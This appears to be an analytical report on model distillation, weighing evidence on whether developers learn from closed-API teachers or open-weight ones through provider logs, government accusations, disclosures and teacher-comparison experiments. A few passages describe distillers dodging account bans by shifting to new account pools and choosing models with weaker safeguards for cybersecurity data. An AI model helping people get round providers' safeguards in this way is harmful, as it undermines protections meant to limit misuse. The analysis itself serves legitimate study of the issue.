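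(Uren also reports that some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly send the requests to a cheaper or open-weight one. Some developers who thought they were buying Claude's answers may have been distilling from an open-weight model after all.)

Convenience could explain some of the rest. With an API, a developer pays only for what it uses and doesn't have to commit to a large cluster. This explanation is plausible for a small team running a short experiment. It is less so for companies that already run large models for the public, although even they might prefer to keep their chips for training.

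Some of the traffic had purposes other than teaching. Alibaba's use of Claude for engineering shows that it valued Claude for programming, but it could still have been satisfied with Qwen as a teacher. Grading, by contrast, is a form of data generation. DeepSeek and Zhipu paid to use Claude for grading, presumably because they thought it graded better than what they had. That doesn't show they needed Claude to write the solutions.

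Xu's explanation, a shortage of data, also accounts for only part of the pattern. A company that lacks answers doesn't need Claude, since an open-weight teacher can write them too. A company that lacks realistic requests might have a reason to choose Claude, because the transcripts SenseTime bought contained questions from real users, which a self-hosted model can only imitate. But Alibaba has plenty of users and still ran the largest campaign, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that companies like it need distillation less.

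Interconnects suggests that closed teachers help a lot in some areas and hardly at all in others, and I find this the most convincing alternative.

The article reports that distilling quickly from the best model can produce "massive performance boosts" in a skill that a developer has no pipeline of its own to train. In maths, by contrast, many models are now good enough to serve as teachers. In February the article predicted that Claude's lead in agentic work would shrink over the next few months. Alibaba was still targeting agentic tasks and software engineering between May and July, so either the lead lasted longer than predicted or each new Claude model renewed it.

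Nearly all the traffic in Anthropic's September counts came before K3's weights were available. What developers paid for Claude that spring is evidence about Claude and the open-weight teachers of that time, but it is weak evidence about whether developers would pay as much now that they can download K3.

The argument also applies only to the examples that developers bought. If a company generates 99% of its data itself and buys the hardest 1%, its purchases show that Claude is better only for that 1%. Developers who were content to use only open-weight teachers don't appear in the evidence. So the campaigns are fairly good evidence that, in the first half of 2026, several well-equipped companies considered Claude a better source of agentic, coding and reasoning data than anything they could run themselves. The campaigns don't show how much data those companies generated on their own machines.

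### When detected traffic falls

Suppose developers start in the middle row of the earlier table, with 20 million examples from closed APIs and 180 million from elsewhere, and the detected count then falls from 10 million to 1 million. At least three different changes would produce that fall:

| What developers did | *d* | From closed APIs | From elsewhere | Total | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
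| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 20 million | 180 million | 200 million | 10 million |
| Gave up most closed-API use | 0.5 | 2 million | 180 million | 182 million | 1 million |
| Hid their closed-API use better | 0.05 | 20 million | 180 million | 200 million | 1 million |
| Moved most of it to a self-hosted teacher | 0.5 | 2 million | 198 million | 200 million | 1 million |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, that the data distillers harvest from Claude has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. That amount could fall even if distillers sent as many requests as before, but Anthropic also refused many requests. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and refused paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. The developers who wanted those tokens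 either went without or got them from another model.

Distillers who get only summaries of Claude's reasoning now have a stronger reason to try an open-weight teacher, because they can use its full reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, as 许 describes them, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. These distillers might now do better with an open-weight teacher even if it is somewhat weaker than Claude.

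Anthropic reports that when Zhipu gave up on getting cybersecurity data from Fable, its employees moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba kept the same teacher and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to 许, Anthropic warns that distillers can turn to less protected models if other companies don't build similar defences.

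Anthropic could follow both moves because some of the traffic still came to Claude. If Zhipu had moved to an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would have seen only that the requests to Fable stopped. A government that relied on providers' counts to check an agreement on training could not have told this from compliance.

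## The public record: how many known teachers were closed

A student's teacher can become known through a provider's logs, through a developer who names it when releasing the model, or occasionally through an insider who tells a journalist. The share of closed teachers is very different in each of these groups. Had most been closed in every group, that would have suggested that developers depend mainly on closed APIs.

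### What counts as a case

A case is one developer paired with one family of teacher models. DeepSeek and Claude count as one case, no matter how many Claude models DeepSeek used or how many organisations accused it. OpenAI's closed models, including o3-mini and the rest of its reasoning series, count as one family (GPT), and its open-weight gpt-oss models count as another.

The teacher and student must come from different developers. This excludes DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, because DeepSeek generated their training data with its own R1. The teacher must also have produced something used in training, such as solutions, problems or grades. Reusing another model's weights doesn't count. For example, the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi's weights, which doesn't require Kimi to generate anything.

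This count includes only cases where both the teacher and the party distilling from it are named. It excludes the campaign of 100,000 prompts that Google reported in February, because Google didn't identify the sender.

### How the cases came out

Most of the accusations come from Anthropic's reports and from the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. For example, the agencies believe that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model, and that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2. MIT Sloan describes an older case in which OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, after allegations that it had trained a competing model on GPT-generated data.

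Developers' own disclosures look quite different. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. According to the launch post, the company pretrained Inkling from scratch and then ran a first round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data "generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". That round took a small fraction of the computing, and reinforcement learning took most of it. The post doesn't name the other teachers or mention where any of them ran, so Thinking Machines could have hosted Kimi itself or bought its answers.

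Research groups are often more specific. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which tests ways of identifying a student's teacher, uses several models with known teachers. One is s1.1-32B, which learned from DeepSeek's R1. The same university team trained the earlier s1 on reasoning from Google's Gemini. Another is X-Coder, which learned from R1 and Qwen3-235B, using prompts from OpenAI's closed o3-mini.

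Other disclosures come from larger projects. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, generated the reasoning in the OpenThoughts 3 dataset. NVIDIA names Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models among those that generated data for Nemotron 3. The Allen Institute for AI used Qwen and DeepSeek models for Olmo 3, but also OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1. Stanford trained Alpaca on the output of a closed OpenAI model in early 2023.

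Press reports describe one more student model, Meta's Avocado. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta was developing a model under that codename, citing people who declined to speak publicly about internal plans. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, which cites Bloomberg, Meta's team was training it with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Gemma, gpt-oss and most Qwen models are open-weight.

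Gao and Chen report instead, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, that Meta drew on OpenAI's "proprietary systems". The Decoder's account is probably right, because it names a specific model and "proprietary" could easily be a loose paraphrase. The Qwen entry is also a little uncertain. Gao and Chen note that it was unclear which Qwen model Meta used, and Alibaba has kept a few closed. The table below counts all three teachers as open-weight.

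To keep the table short, each line combines a developer's teachers of the same kind, and the last column gives the number of cases.

| Developer (student) | Teacher families | Kind | How it became known | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI; Anthropic; OpenAI | 4 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, K3) | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI; Anthropic | 4 |
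| Moonshot | gpt-oss | Open-weight | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI | 1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude, GPT | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI; Anthropic | 2 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude, Gemini | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI; Anthropic | 2 |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude, GPT | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI | 2 |
| Z.ai | Claude, GPT | Closed | Alleged: NSA, CISA and FBI; Anthropic | 2 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Claude | Closed | Alleged: Anthropic | 1 |
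| SenseTime | Claude | Closed | Alleged: Anthropic | 1 |
| ByteDance | GPT | Closed | Alleged; OpenAI suspended its account | 1 |
| Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Kimi | Open-weight | Admitted: launch post | 1 |
| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo 3) | DeepSeek, Qwen | Open-weight | Admitted: technical report | 2 |
| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo 3) | GPT | Closed | Admitted: technical report | 1 |
| NVIDIA (Nemotron 3) | DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Qwen | Open-weight | Admitted: technical report | 3 |
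| OpenThoughts team (OpenThoughts 3) | Qwen | Open-weight | Admitted: paper and dataset | 1 |
| s1 team (s1.1) | DeepSeek | Open-weight | Admitted: model release | 1 |
| s1 team (s1) | Gemini | Closed | Admitted: paper | 1 |
| X-Coder team | DeepSeek, Qwen | Open-weight | Admitted: model release | 2 |
| X-Coder team | GPT (o3-mini, for prompts) | Closed | Admitted: model release | 1 |
| Stanford (Alpaca) | GPT | Closed | Admitted: model release | 1 |
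| Meta (Avocado) | Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen | Open-weight | Reported: Bloomberg's sources | 3 |

The shares for the three groups are:

| Group | Cases | Closed | Closed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accusations | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Developers' disclosures | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Press reports | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The disclosure figure is uncertain. If o3-mini's prompts for X-Coder didn't count as teaching, the figure would be 3 of 13, or 23%. A longer search through research papers would also turn up many more cases of both closed and open teachers. The press figure comes from one story about one model. If Gao and Chen were right about OpenAI, and if the Qwen model Meta used was closed, the press figure would be two in three.

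### Why the accusations are nearly all about closed models

Providers see only the traffic to their own servers, so close to 100% of their accusations will involve closed teachers, however often developers use open ones. Suppose an industry has 100 cases of distillation, 80 of them with closed teachers, and providers identify half of those 80. They would make 40 accusations, all with closed teachers. If only 8 of the 100 cases had closed teachers, the same detection rate would produce 4 accusations, again all with closed teachers. The closed share of accusations therefore doesn't show how common closed teachers are.

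The makers of open-weight models also have little to complain about, since distilling from their models generally breaks no licence.

The accusations are also selective in that all nine accused developers are Chinese. The providers' bans on building competing models apply to American customers too, but perhaps few of those customers have broken the rule. Providers may also deal with domestic customers privately, since they can warn a customer they know or close its account. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI was specifically about companies based in China, so it would leave out American offenders in any case.

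Disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, toward open-weight teachers. A company that trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms has a reason to leave that out of its technical report, while a company that used an open-weight teacher can usually disclose it without risk. All four disclosed cases of closed teachers come from research projects. These projects have less to lose from disclosure than a company that sells its model, and their readers expect to be told how the data was made.

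In nine of the ten disclosed cases with an open-weight teacher, the teacher was a Chinese model; the exception is NVIDIA's use of gpt-oss. This pattern supports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's claim that American developers learn from Chinese models.

### Why the groups don't add up to a rate

Across the three groups, 23 of the 37 cases (62%) are closed. That share depends on how many cases of each kind are on the list, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all teachers that are closed.

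The combined share of closed teachers depends heavily on which sources are counted. Without the agencies' advisory, nine accusations would remain, all involving closed teachers: Anthropic's seven, OpenAI's against DeepSeek and the one against ByteDance. The combined share would then be 13 of 26, or 50%, a drop of 12 percentage points with no change in what developers did. Adding 100 small models whose makers name an open-weight teacher would lower the original 62% to 17%.

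The count also gives every case the same weight, whether it involved 1,000 examples from Gemini, as in s1, or the 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A rate weighted by the amount of data would be more useful, but few disclosures give the number of tokens each teacher generated, and the providers count exchanges instead.

Measuring the true share of closed teachers would require a sample of developers chosen without regard to how they obtained their data, and full answers from all of them. None of the three groups comes close to meeting those conditions. The record does show that serious developers use both closed and open-weight teachers. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines wouldn't have trained major models on open-weight teachers' output if that output were worthless.

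### The gpt-oss-20b entry

One of the 20 accusations concerns an open-weight model. The NSA, CISA and FBI list "GPT-oss-20b", the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, among those they say Moonshot used to distil software engineering, maths and other capabilities. This is an odd entry in an advisory about the extraction of "restricted proprietary functionalities", because the model's licence doesn't forbid training on its outputs. The agencies give no date, volume or source for the accusation.

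If Moonshot ran the model itself, the only record routinely kept outside the company might be a download log, which wouldn't show how Moonshot used the weights.

Moonshot's finished models probably wouldn't settle the matter either. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that released artifacts alone don't reveal whether a student was trained on a provider's outputs. Its method compares a student's answers with those of candidate teachers and looks for recurring patterns of syntax. Investigators using such a method would have had to suspect gpt-oss-20b already, then separate its influence from that of the six other OpenAI models on Moonshot's list.

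There are a few ways the agencies could have found out:

- **A third-party host.** Moonshot may have rented gpt-oss-20b instead of installing it. According to the advisory, Chinese companies send requests through cloud providers and aggregators, services that relay requests to many different models. An aggregator's log for one customer could easily show gpt-oss-20b alongside Claude and Gemini.
- **Intelligence.** Intercepted messages, internal code or an informant could reveal the use of a model even on Moonshot's own servers.
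- **Moonshot itself.** Its staff may have mentioned the model in a paper or in published code.

The entry could also be a mistake. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024 and the earliest date the agencies give for Moonshot's campaign is mid-2025. Someone seems to have merged several records without checking them against each other. A small model in a company's records might also have been used only for a benchmark comparison, not for training.

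The host explanation is perhaps the most likely, because it requires no source beyond the kind of traffic records that the rest of the advisory discusses. The main reason to doubt it is that Moonshot runs models with a trillion or more parameters and could easily have installed a model of this size.

None of these explanations involves a provider detecting a self-hosted teacher. If a host's log exposed Moonshot, the model wasn't self-hosted. If an informant exposed it, the finding came from intelligence work, which a company like Anthropic can't do on its own. Governments may well be able to discover things that providers can't, but one unexplained line in a list is weak evidence that they can.

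### Who wrote the public datasets

Many developers download ready-made training data, so an audit of public datasets could measure the share of teachers that were closed in at least one part of the industry, without relying on accusations. The auditors would identify which model wrote each dataset and total the results, preferably weighted by tokens or downloads so that a tiny dataset didn't count as much as a huge one. Nobody seems to have published such shares. Existing audits deal mostly with licences and how datasets derive from one another.

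*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) comes fairly close to counting closed teachers. It audited the licences and origins of fine-tuning collections and labelled those that include text generated by OpenAI's models, since that could affect whether a company may use them commercially. But this label doesn't separate closed teachers from open-weight ones in general, and the audit predates R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, so its results don't describe today's datasets.

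*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent map of how text datasets derive from one another. Starting with 83 widely used datasets, AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts for each one, identified the datasets it was built from, and then did the same for those. The resulting map has 430 datasets and 971 links between them. The agents also recorded how each dataset was derived from its source, for example by distilling a model's reasoning. Some of the material for a count of teachers may therefore already exist, but the paper's analysis is about duplicated data and leaked test questions.

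Those results show why a count would be hard to do well. Maths datasets had almost three generations of ancestors on average. The dataset Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in the maths benchmark Omni-Math, which its makers had never deliberately included, because the questions had come in through its sources. A closed model's answers could spread in the same way into a dataset whose documentation lists only an open-weight teacher.

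The agents could also follow only documented sources. They traced 68% of the general-purpose datasets back to a point where either the data was original or no earlier source could be identified. Original data is apparently uncommon among newer releases. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets rework existing ones, and distillation from stronger models is a common method.

Individual developers sometimes do this tracing for their own data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open recipe for post-training, lists the public datasets it used and what is known about their origin:

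| Dataset | Models named as writing at least part of it |
| --- | --- |
| Toucan-1.5M | Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2, gpt-oss |
| Superior-Reasoning-SFT-gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b |
| Logics-STEM-SFT-Dataset-Open-1.6M | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Scale-SWE-Distilled | None; the entry gives only the source of the tasks |
| Ring-lite-sft-data | None; the entry gives only the source of the problems |

Every model named in these entries is open-weight, but two of the five entries name no model. One of those two is for a dataset with "Distilled" in its title, which must have had a teacher. The provenance column describes the datasets as released, and the Rufus-Air team may have regenerated some of the responses. The student may therefore not have been trained on all of these models' answers, so Rufus-Air isn't in the table of cases. Counting it would add four open-weight teachers and lower the closed share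 of disclosures from 29% to 22%.

The example also shows that a developer can distil from gpt-oss or R1 without running either model, by downloading text that someone else generated with it. The same can happen with closed models. A dataset called "Fable-5-traces" has ranked first by popularity among the about 1.06 million datasets on Hugging Face. The title doesn't prove where the contents came from. If they came from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could at most have seen the accounts that collected them, and would have no record of who trained on them afterwards.

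### Who is missing

Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in their metadata, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licences get lost between datasets, models and applications, could include only those. It notes that the effect of this selection is unclear, since models that declare their data may follow licences better or worse than the rest. Similarly, models whose teachers are known may have used closed teachers more or less often than the rest. Even when a model's dataset is declared, the declaration doesn't identify the model that generated the data.

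Large companies can disclose just as little. Meta's first new model in a year, Muse Spark, was closed, and *Life After Llama* lists its training data and methods among the things Meta didn't disclose. Whether or not Muse Spark is the model Meta had been calling Avocado, outsiders couldn't identify a teacher from the company's announcement. The three Avocado cases are publicly known only because a few people talked to Bloomberg.

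Inkling could easily have been missing from the public record too. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published three documents about the model, and only the launch post discloses that it used a Chinese teacher. The *Inkling Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes the training data as public, acquired from third parties, or "synthetically generated or augmented". Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* confirms in one sentence that the company uses synthetic data, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in that document.

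Researchers who work on detection suspect that much more distillation happens than the record shows. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* needed students for its controlled experiments that hadn't already learned from the candidate teachers. It mainly paired models from different American companies, where legal restrictions make earlier distillation less likely, because "most state-of-the-art LLMs may already have been distilled from each other". This claim is a working assumption, not a finding, but if it is even roughly right, the 37 cases are a small part of the total.

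The counting rule also leaves out developers who use their own models as teachers, and they may be the largest group it omits. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have strong models, some of them unreleased, and can generate as much data with them as their hardware allows.

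## Experiments that compare open and closed teachers

If an open-weight teacher works as well as a closed one, a developer loses little by moving data generation onto its own hardware. The direct test is to have both kinds of teacher answer the same questions, train identical students on the answers and compare the students' scores. Few published experiments do this, and those with recent models have conflicting results. Many more compare open-weight teachers with each other. In those experiments, a model's own test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches.

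### Closed and open teachers side by side

The most careful recent comparison comes from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a project to build a public dataset of agentic trajectories, which are records of a model carrying out a task step by step on a computer. The researchers had five teachers attempt the same mix of tasks and collected 10,000 trajectories from each. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on each set and ran every student three times on each test task.

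Four of the teachers were open-weight: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and three of Z.ai's GLM models. The fifth was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the strongest of the five on these tests. The students scored as follows, in percent:

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
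| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

Terminal-Bench has hard command-line tasks, and TBLite has similar tasks with a wider range of difficulty. The closed teacher came last on all three benchmarks. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so its gap to the three best teachers isn't noise.

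Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 to write their full dataset of 100,000 trajectories. After training on it, a larger student, Qwen3-32B, averaged 44.8% on seven agentic benchmarks, up from 22.8%. The best earlier model of that kind, trained on another group's open data, averaged 40.9%.

*Probing to Refine* (2026) has a smaller comparison with older models. It mainly used Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher, then repeated the work with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B to test whether the results depended on a proprietary model. With Llama as the teacher, the student, Gemma-7B, typically came within 1 or 2% of its scores with Gemini. Llama was slightly weaker than Gemini on some of the harder reasoning tasks, but this hardly affected the student.

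In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) took a public collection of about a million conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT models and had over 50 open-weight models write new replies to the same prompts. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on replies from some of these models. As the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations, students trained on the GPT replies stopped improving fairly early, while students trained on replies from three open-weight models kept improving. Most of the GPT replies came from GPT-3.5, though, so the difference probably reflects that model's age more than the fact that it is closed.

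The main result favoring a closed teacher comes from *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026). A student model taught by Claude Fable 5 scored 18 and 28 points higher on two coding tests than the same model taught by Qwen3.8-Max, which is apparently the large Qwen model that Alibaba licenses with restrictions. Wang trained each student only once, and the students' scores varied widely during training, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

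Wang's result and the GPT-5.3-Codex result can both be right. Fable 5 is a newer and stronger model. Wang's Fable data also included the model's reasoning, which a customer doesn't normally receive.

### OpenThoughts 3

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data and used the results to create the OpenThoughts 3 dataset. In each experiment, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They varied where the questions came from, how to filter them, how many answers to collect for each, whether to discard bad answers and which teacher to use.

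They had used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because most reasoning datasets did. In the last round they compared it with Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, all open-weight. They ran the comparison separately for code questions and maths questions, and tested every student on eight benchmarks:

| Teacher | Code questions: all eight tests | Code questions: code tests | Maths questions: all eight tests | Maths questions: maths tests |
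| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

QwQ's students did better overall than R1's, although R1 is the larger model (671 billion parameters to QwQ's 32 billion) and scores higher on several of the tests. R1 beats QwQ by 9 points on CodeElo (competitive programming), 8 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 23 on JEEBench (problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam).

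Guha and colleagues then had QwQ write the full dataset of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, with up to 16 answers to the same question. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, did much better than the small model DeepSeek had made from R1's own reasoning:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
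| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Average of 12 tests | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

This comparison shows how well a 7-billion-parameter student can perform when an open-weight model writes all the solutions. It doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher, because DeepSeek used fewer examples (800,000) and started from a different Qwen model.

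The project also used closed models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the code questions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the maths and science questions so that the team could keep those with the longest answers. Selecting questions this way raised the students' average by about 4 to 6 points over choosing at random, which is more than the team gained by replacing R1 with QwQ. Raoof and colleagues used a small GPT-5 model in a similar way. An open-weight model could presumably rate or answer the questions too.

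The Allen Institute for AI built on OpenThoughts in its recipe for Olmo 3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Olmo models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that both projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model".

### Why the strongest model may not teach best

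Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested this more systematically. Eleven open-weight teachers solved the same 5,000 maths problems, and five students trained on each teacher's solutions, for 55 pairings in all. The team did this three times with fresh solutions and averaged the results over four maths tests. The table has eight of the teachers, and its last column is a simple average over the five students:

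| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Students' average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 92.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235 billion | 91.2 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 88.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 50.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 49.7 |
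| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 32.4 |

The smallest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced the best students on average. Four of the five students were also Qwen models, which could favour Qwen teachers. But the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did as well with the small Qwen teacher (28.2) as with R1 (28.1).

**Fit with the student.** Yang and colleagues think the main reason is how well a solution suits the student. A student learns little from text it would have written anyway, and it struggles to absorb text in a style far from anything it knows. They measure the balance with a ratio, where lower is better:

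ratio = Σⱼ rank(*u*ⱼ) / Σⱼ −log *p*(*u*ⱼ)

The denominator is the ordinary SFT loss on the teacher's tokens, *u*ⱼ. The rank is the token's position in the student's list of possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely.

In the coat problem, the student gave "80" a probability of 0.3 and ranked only "100" higher. The rank is 2 and the loss is 1.2, so the ratio of rank to loss is about 1.7. If the student had given "80" a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be 1 / 0.105, or about 9.5. If the teacher had used an odd word that the student ranked 60th, with a probability of 0.001, the ratio would be 60 / 6.9, or about 8.7. The most useful tokens are those with a low ratio, which the student ranks near the top but doesn't give a high probability.

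The ratio tracked the students' final scores closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). The loss alone predicted the scores less well. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, solutions from Mistral's Magistral-Small had the lowest average loss per token, 0.55, and produced a score of 47.6. Solutions from Qwen3-8B had a higher loss, 0.65, but produced a higher score, 52.0. Solutions from gpt-oss-20b had a loss of 1.36 and produced a score of 42.7.

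Fit can't be the whole story. Wang's student was a Qwen model, and it still learned more from Fable 5 than from Qwen3.8-Max.

**Length.** Raoof and colleagues trained one student on trajectories of five or more turns and another on a random selection, with about 145 million tokens in each set. The first student averaged 18.0 and the second 14.5. A very strong teacher may finish a task in a few steps, which gives its students few examples of exploring a problem or recovering from a mistake. That might be why GPT-5.3-Codex's students did so badly. Length seems to matter less in maths. When Guha and colleagues kept only the shortest answers, their student scored half a point lower than one trained on a random selection, which is within the margin of error.

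A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes, but this seems to help students surprisingly little. Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried several ways of discarding the worse half, including having a GPT model check the answers. None of the filters helped enough to justify discarding data. If students learn nearly as much from a mixture of right and wrong answers, a teacher with fewer wrong answers has less of an advantage.

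*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.2 3B learned from the closed models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. After training on the teachers' reasoning, it scored between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Summaries of the reasoning helped, but less than the full text. This student's score depended far more on how much of the reasoning it saw than on which company's model wrote it.

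Hidden reasoning might also explain GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results, since OpenAI doesn't return its models' reasoning in full. But the evidence for this is mixed. Raoof and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter students with a chat format meant for models that don't reason before answering, so those students may not have seen much of the open-weight teachers' reasoning either.

**Control over the teacher.** Someone who runs a teacher can also adapt its output to the student. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) presents a method that uses the student to help select the reasoning while the teacher is still generating it. API customers can't do that because they control only the prompt, but they can use a simpler method: collect several finished solutions and keep the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. In a test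 on solutions by R1, selecting this way raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's scores by 4 points on average. Yang and colleagues found that the most familiar text isn't the best, but they were comparing different teachers, whereas every solution in this test came from the same one.

Feuer and Hegde's results suggest that students don't reliably inherit their teachers' strengths. They compared two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, on six benchmarks. The teacher that scored higher also had the higher-scoring student on three of them, as chance would predict. In a comparison of six teachers, the choice of teacher greatly affected students' chat style but had very little effect on their knowledge. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better reply, the Qwen model's student scored 41 and the others scored between 13 and 25. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, all six students scored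 between 29% and 33%.

The choice of tasks may affect a student's performance more than the choice of teacher. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of tasks with GLM-4.7 as the teacher, and their students' average scores ranged from 2.0% to 18.8%. In the comparison of teachers, the range was 11.9% to 18.6%. Lambert also says that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset. A developer wouldn't solve that problem by hosting its own teacher or using a better one.

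### What small students can't show

Nearly all of these students are small. Most have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. No student in Yang and colleagues' 55 pairings matched its teacher's score. A student that can't learn everything a good teacher could teach it will gain little from a slightly better one. Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba train models that are nearly as strong as the best available teachers, and the teacher's strength could matter much more for those students.

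Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check, such as maths, code and command-line work. Open-weight models are already good at these. The experiments provide much less evidence about writing, legal analysis or scientific judgement, where a stronger teacher's advantage may be harder to replace with more data. The experiments also mostly cover SFT on modest datasets. Raoof and colleagues note that they haven't tested whether their findings hold for millions of trajectories.

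### Domains that are new to the student

Lambert expects closed teachers to help most when a developer moves into a domain where its models are weak. His example is physics, where American companies are far ahead on the CritPt benchmark. A developer could collect physics prompts, have a leading closed model answer them, and use the answers for a first round of SFT.

Suppose an open-weight teacher solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time and a closed model solves it 30% of the time. If the developer collects 16 attempts from each, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, for the open teacher and more than 99% for the closed one. A program that checks answers can then find the right ones. Repeated sampling makes up for much of the open teacher's weakness, but it doesn't help if the teacher never solves such problems.

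This is an expert's judgement, and none of the experiments above tests it. A similar argument appeared in February in Interconnects, but that is Lambert's own newsletter, so the two articles amount to one opinion. Still, the judgement fits the evidence well, because the experiments in which open-weight teachers do best are in domains those teachers already know.

Lambert doesn't think the first round of SFT gets a developer very far, though. The developer must then generate more data, filter it and do a great deal of reinforcement learning, which accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance than it used to. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important overall.

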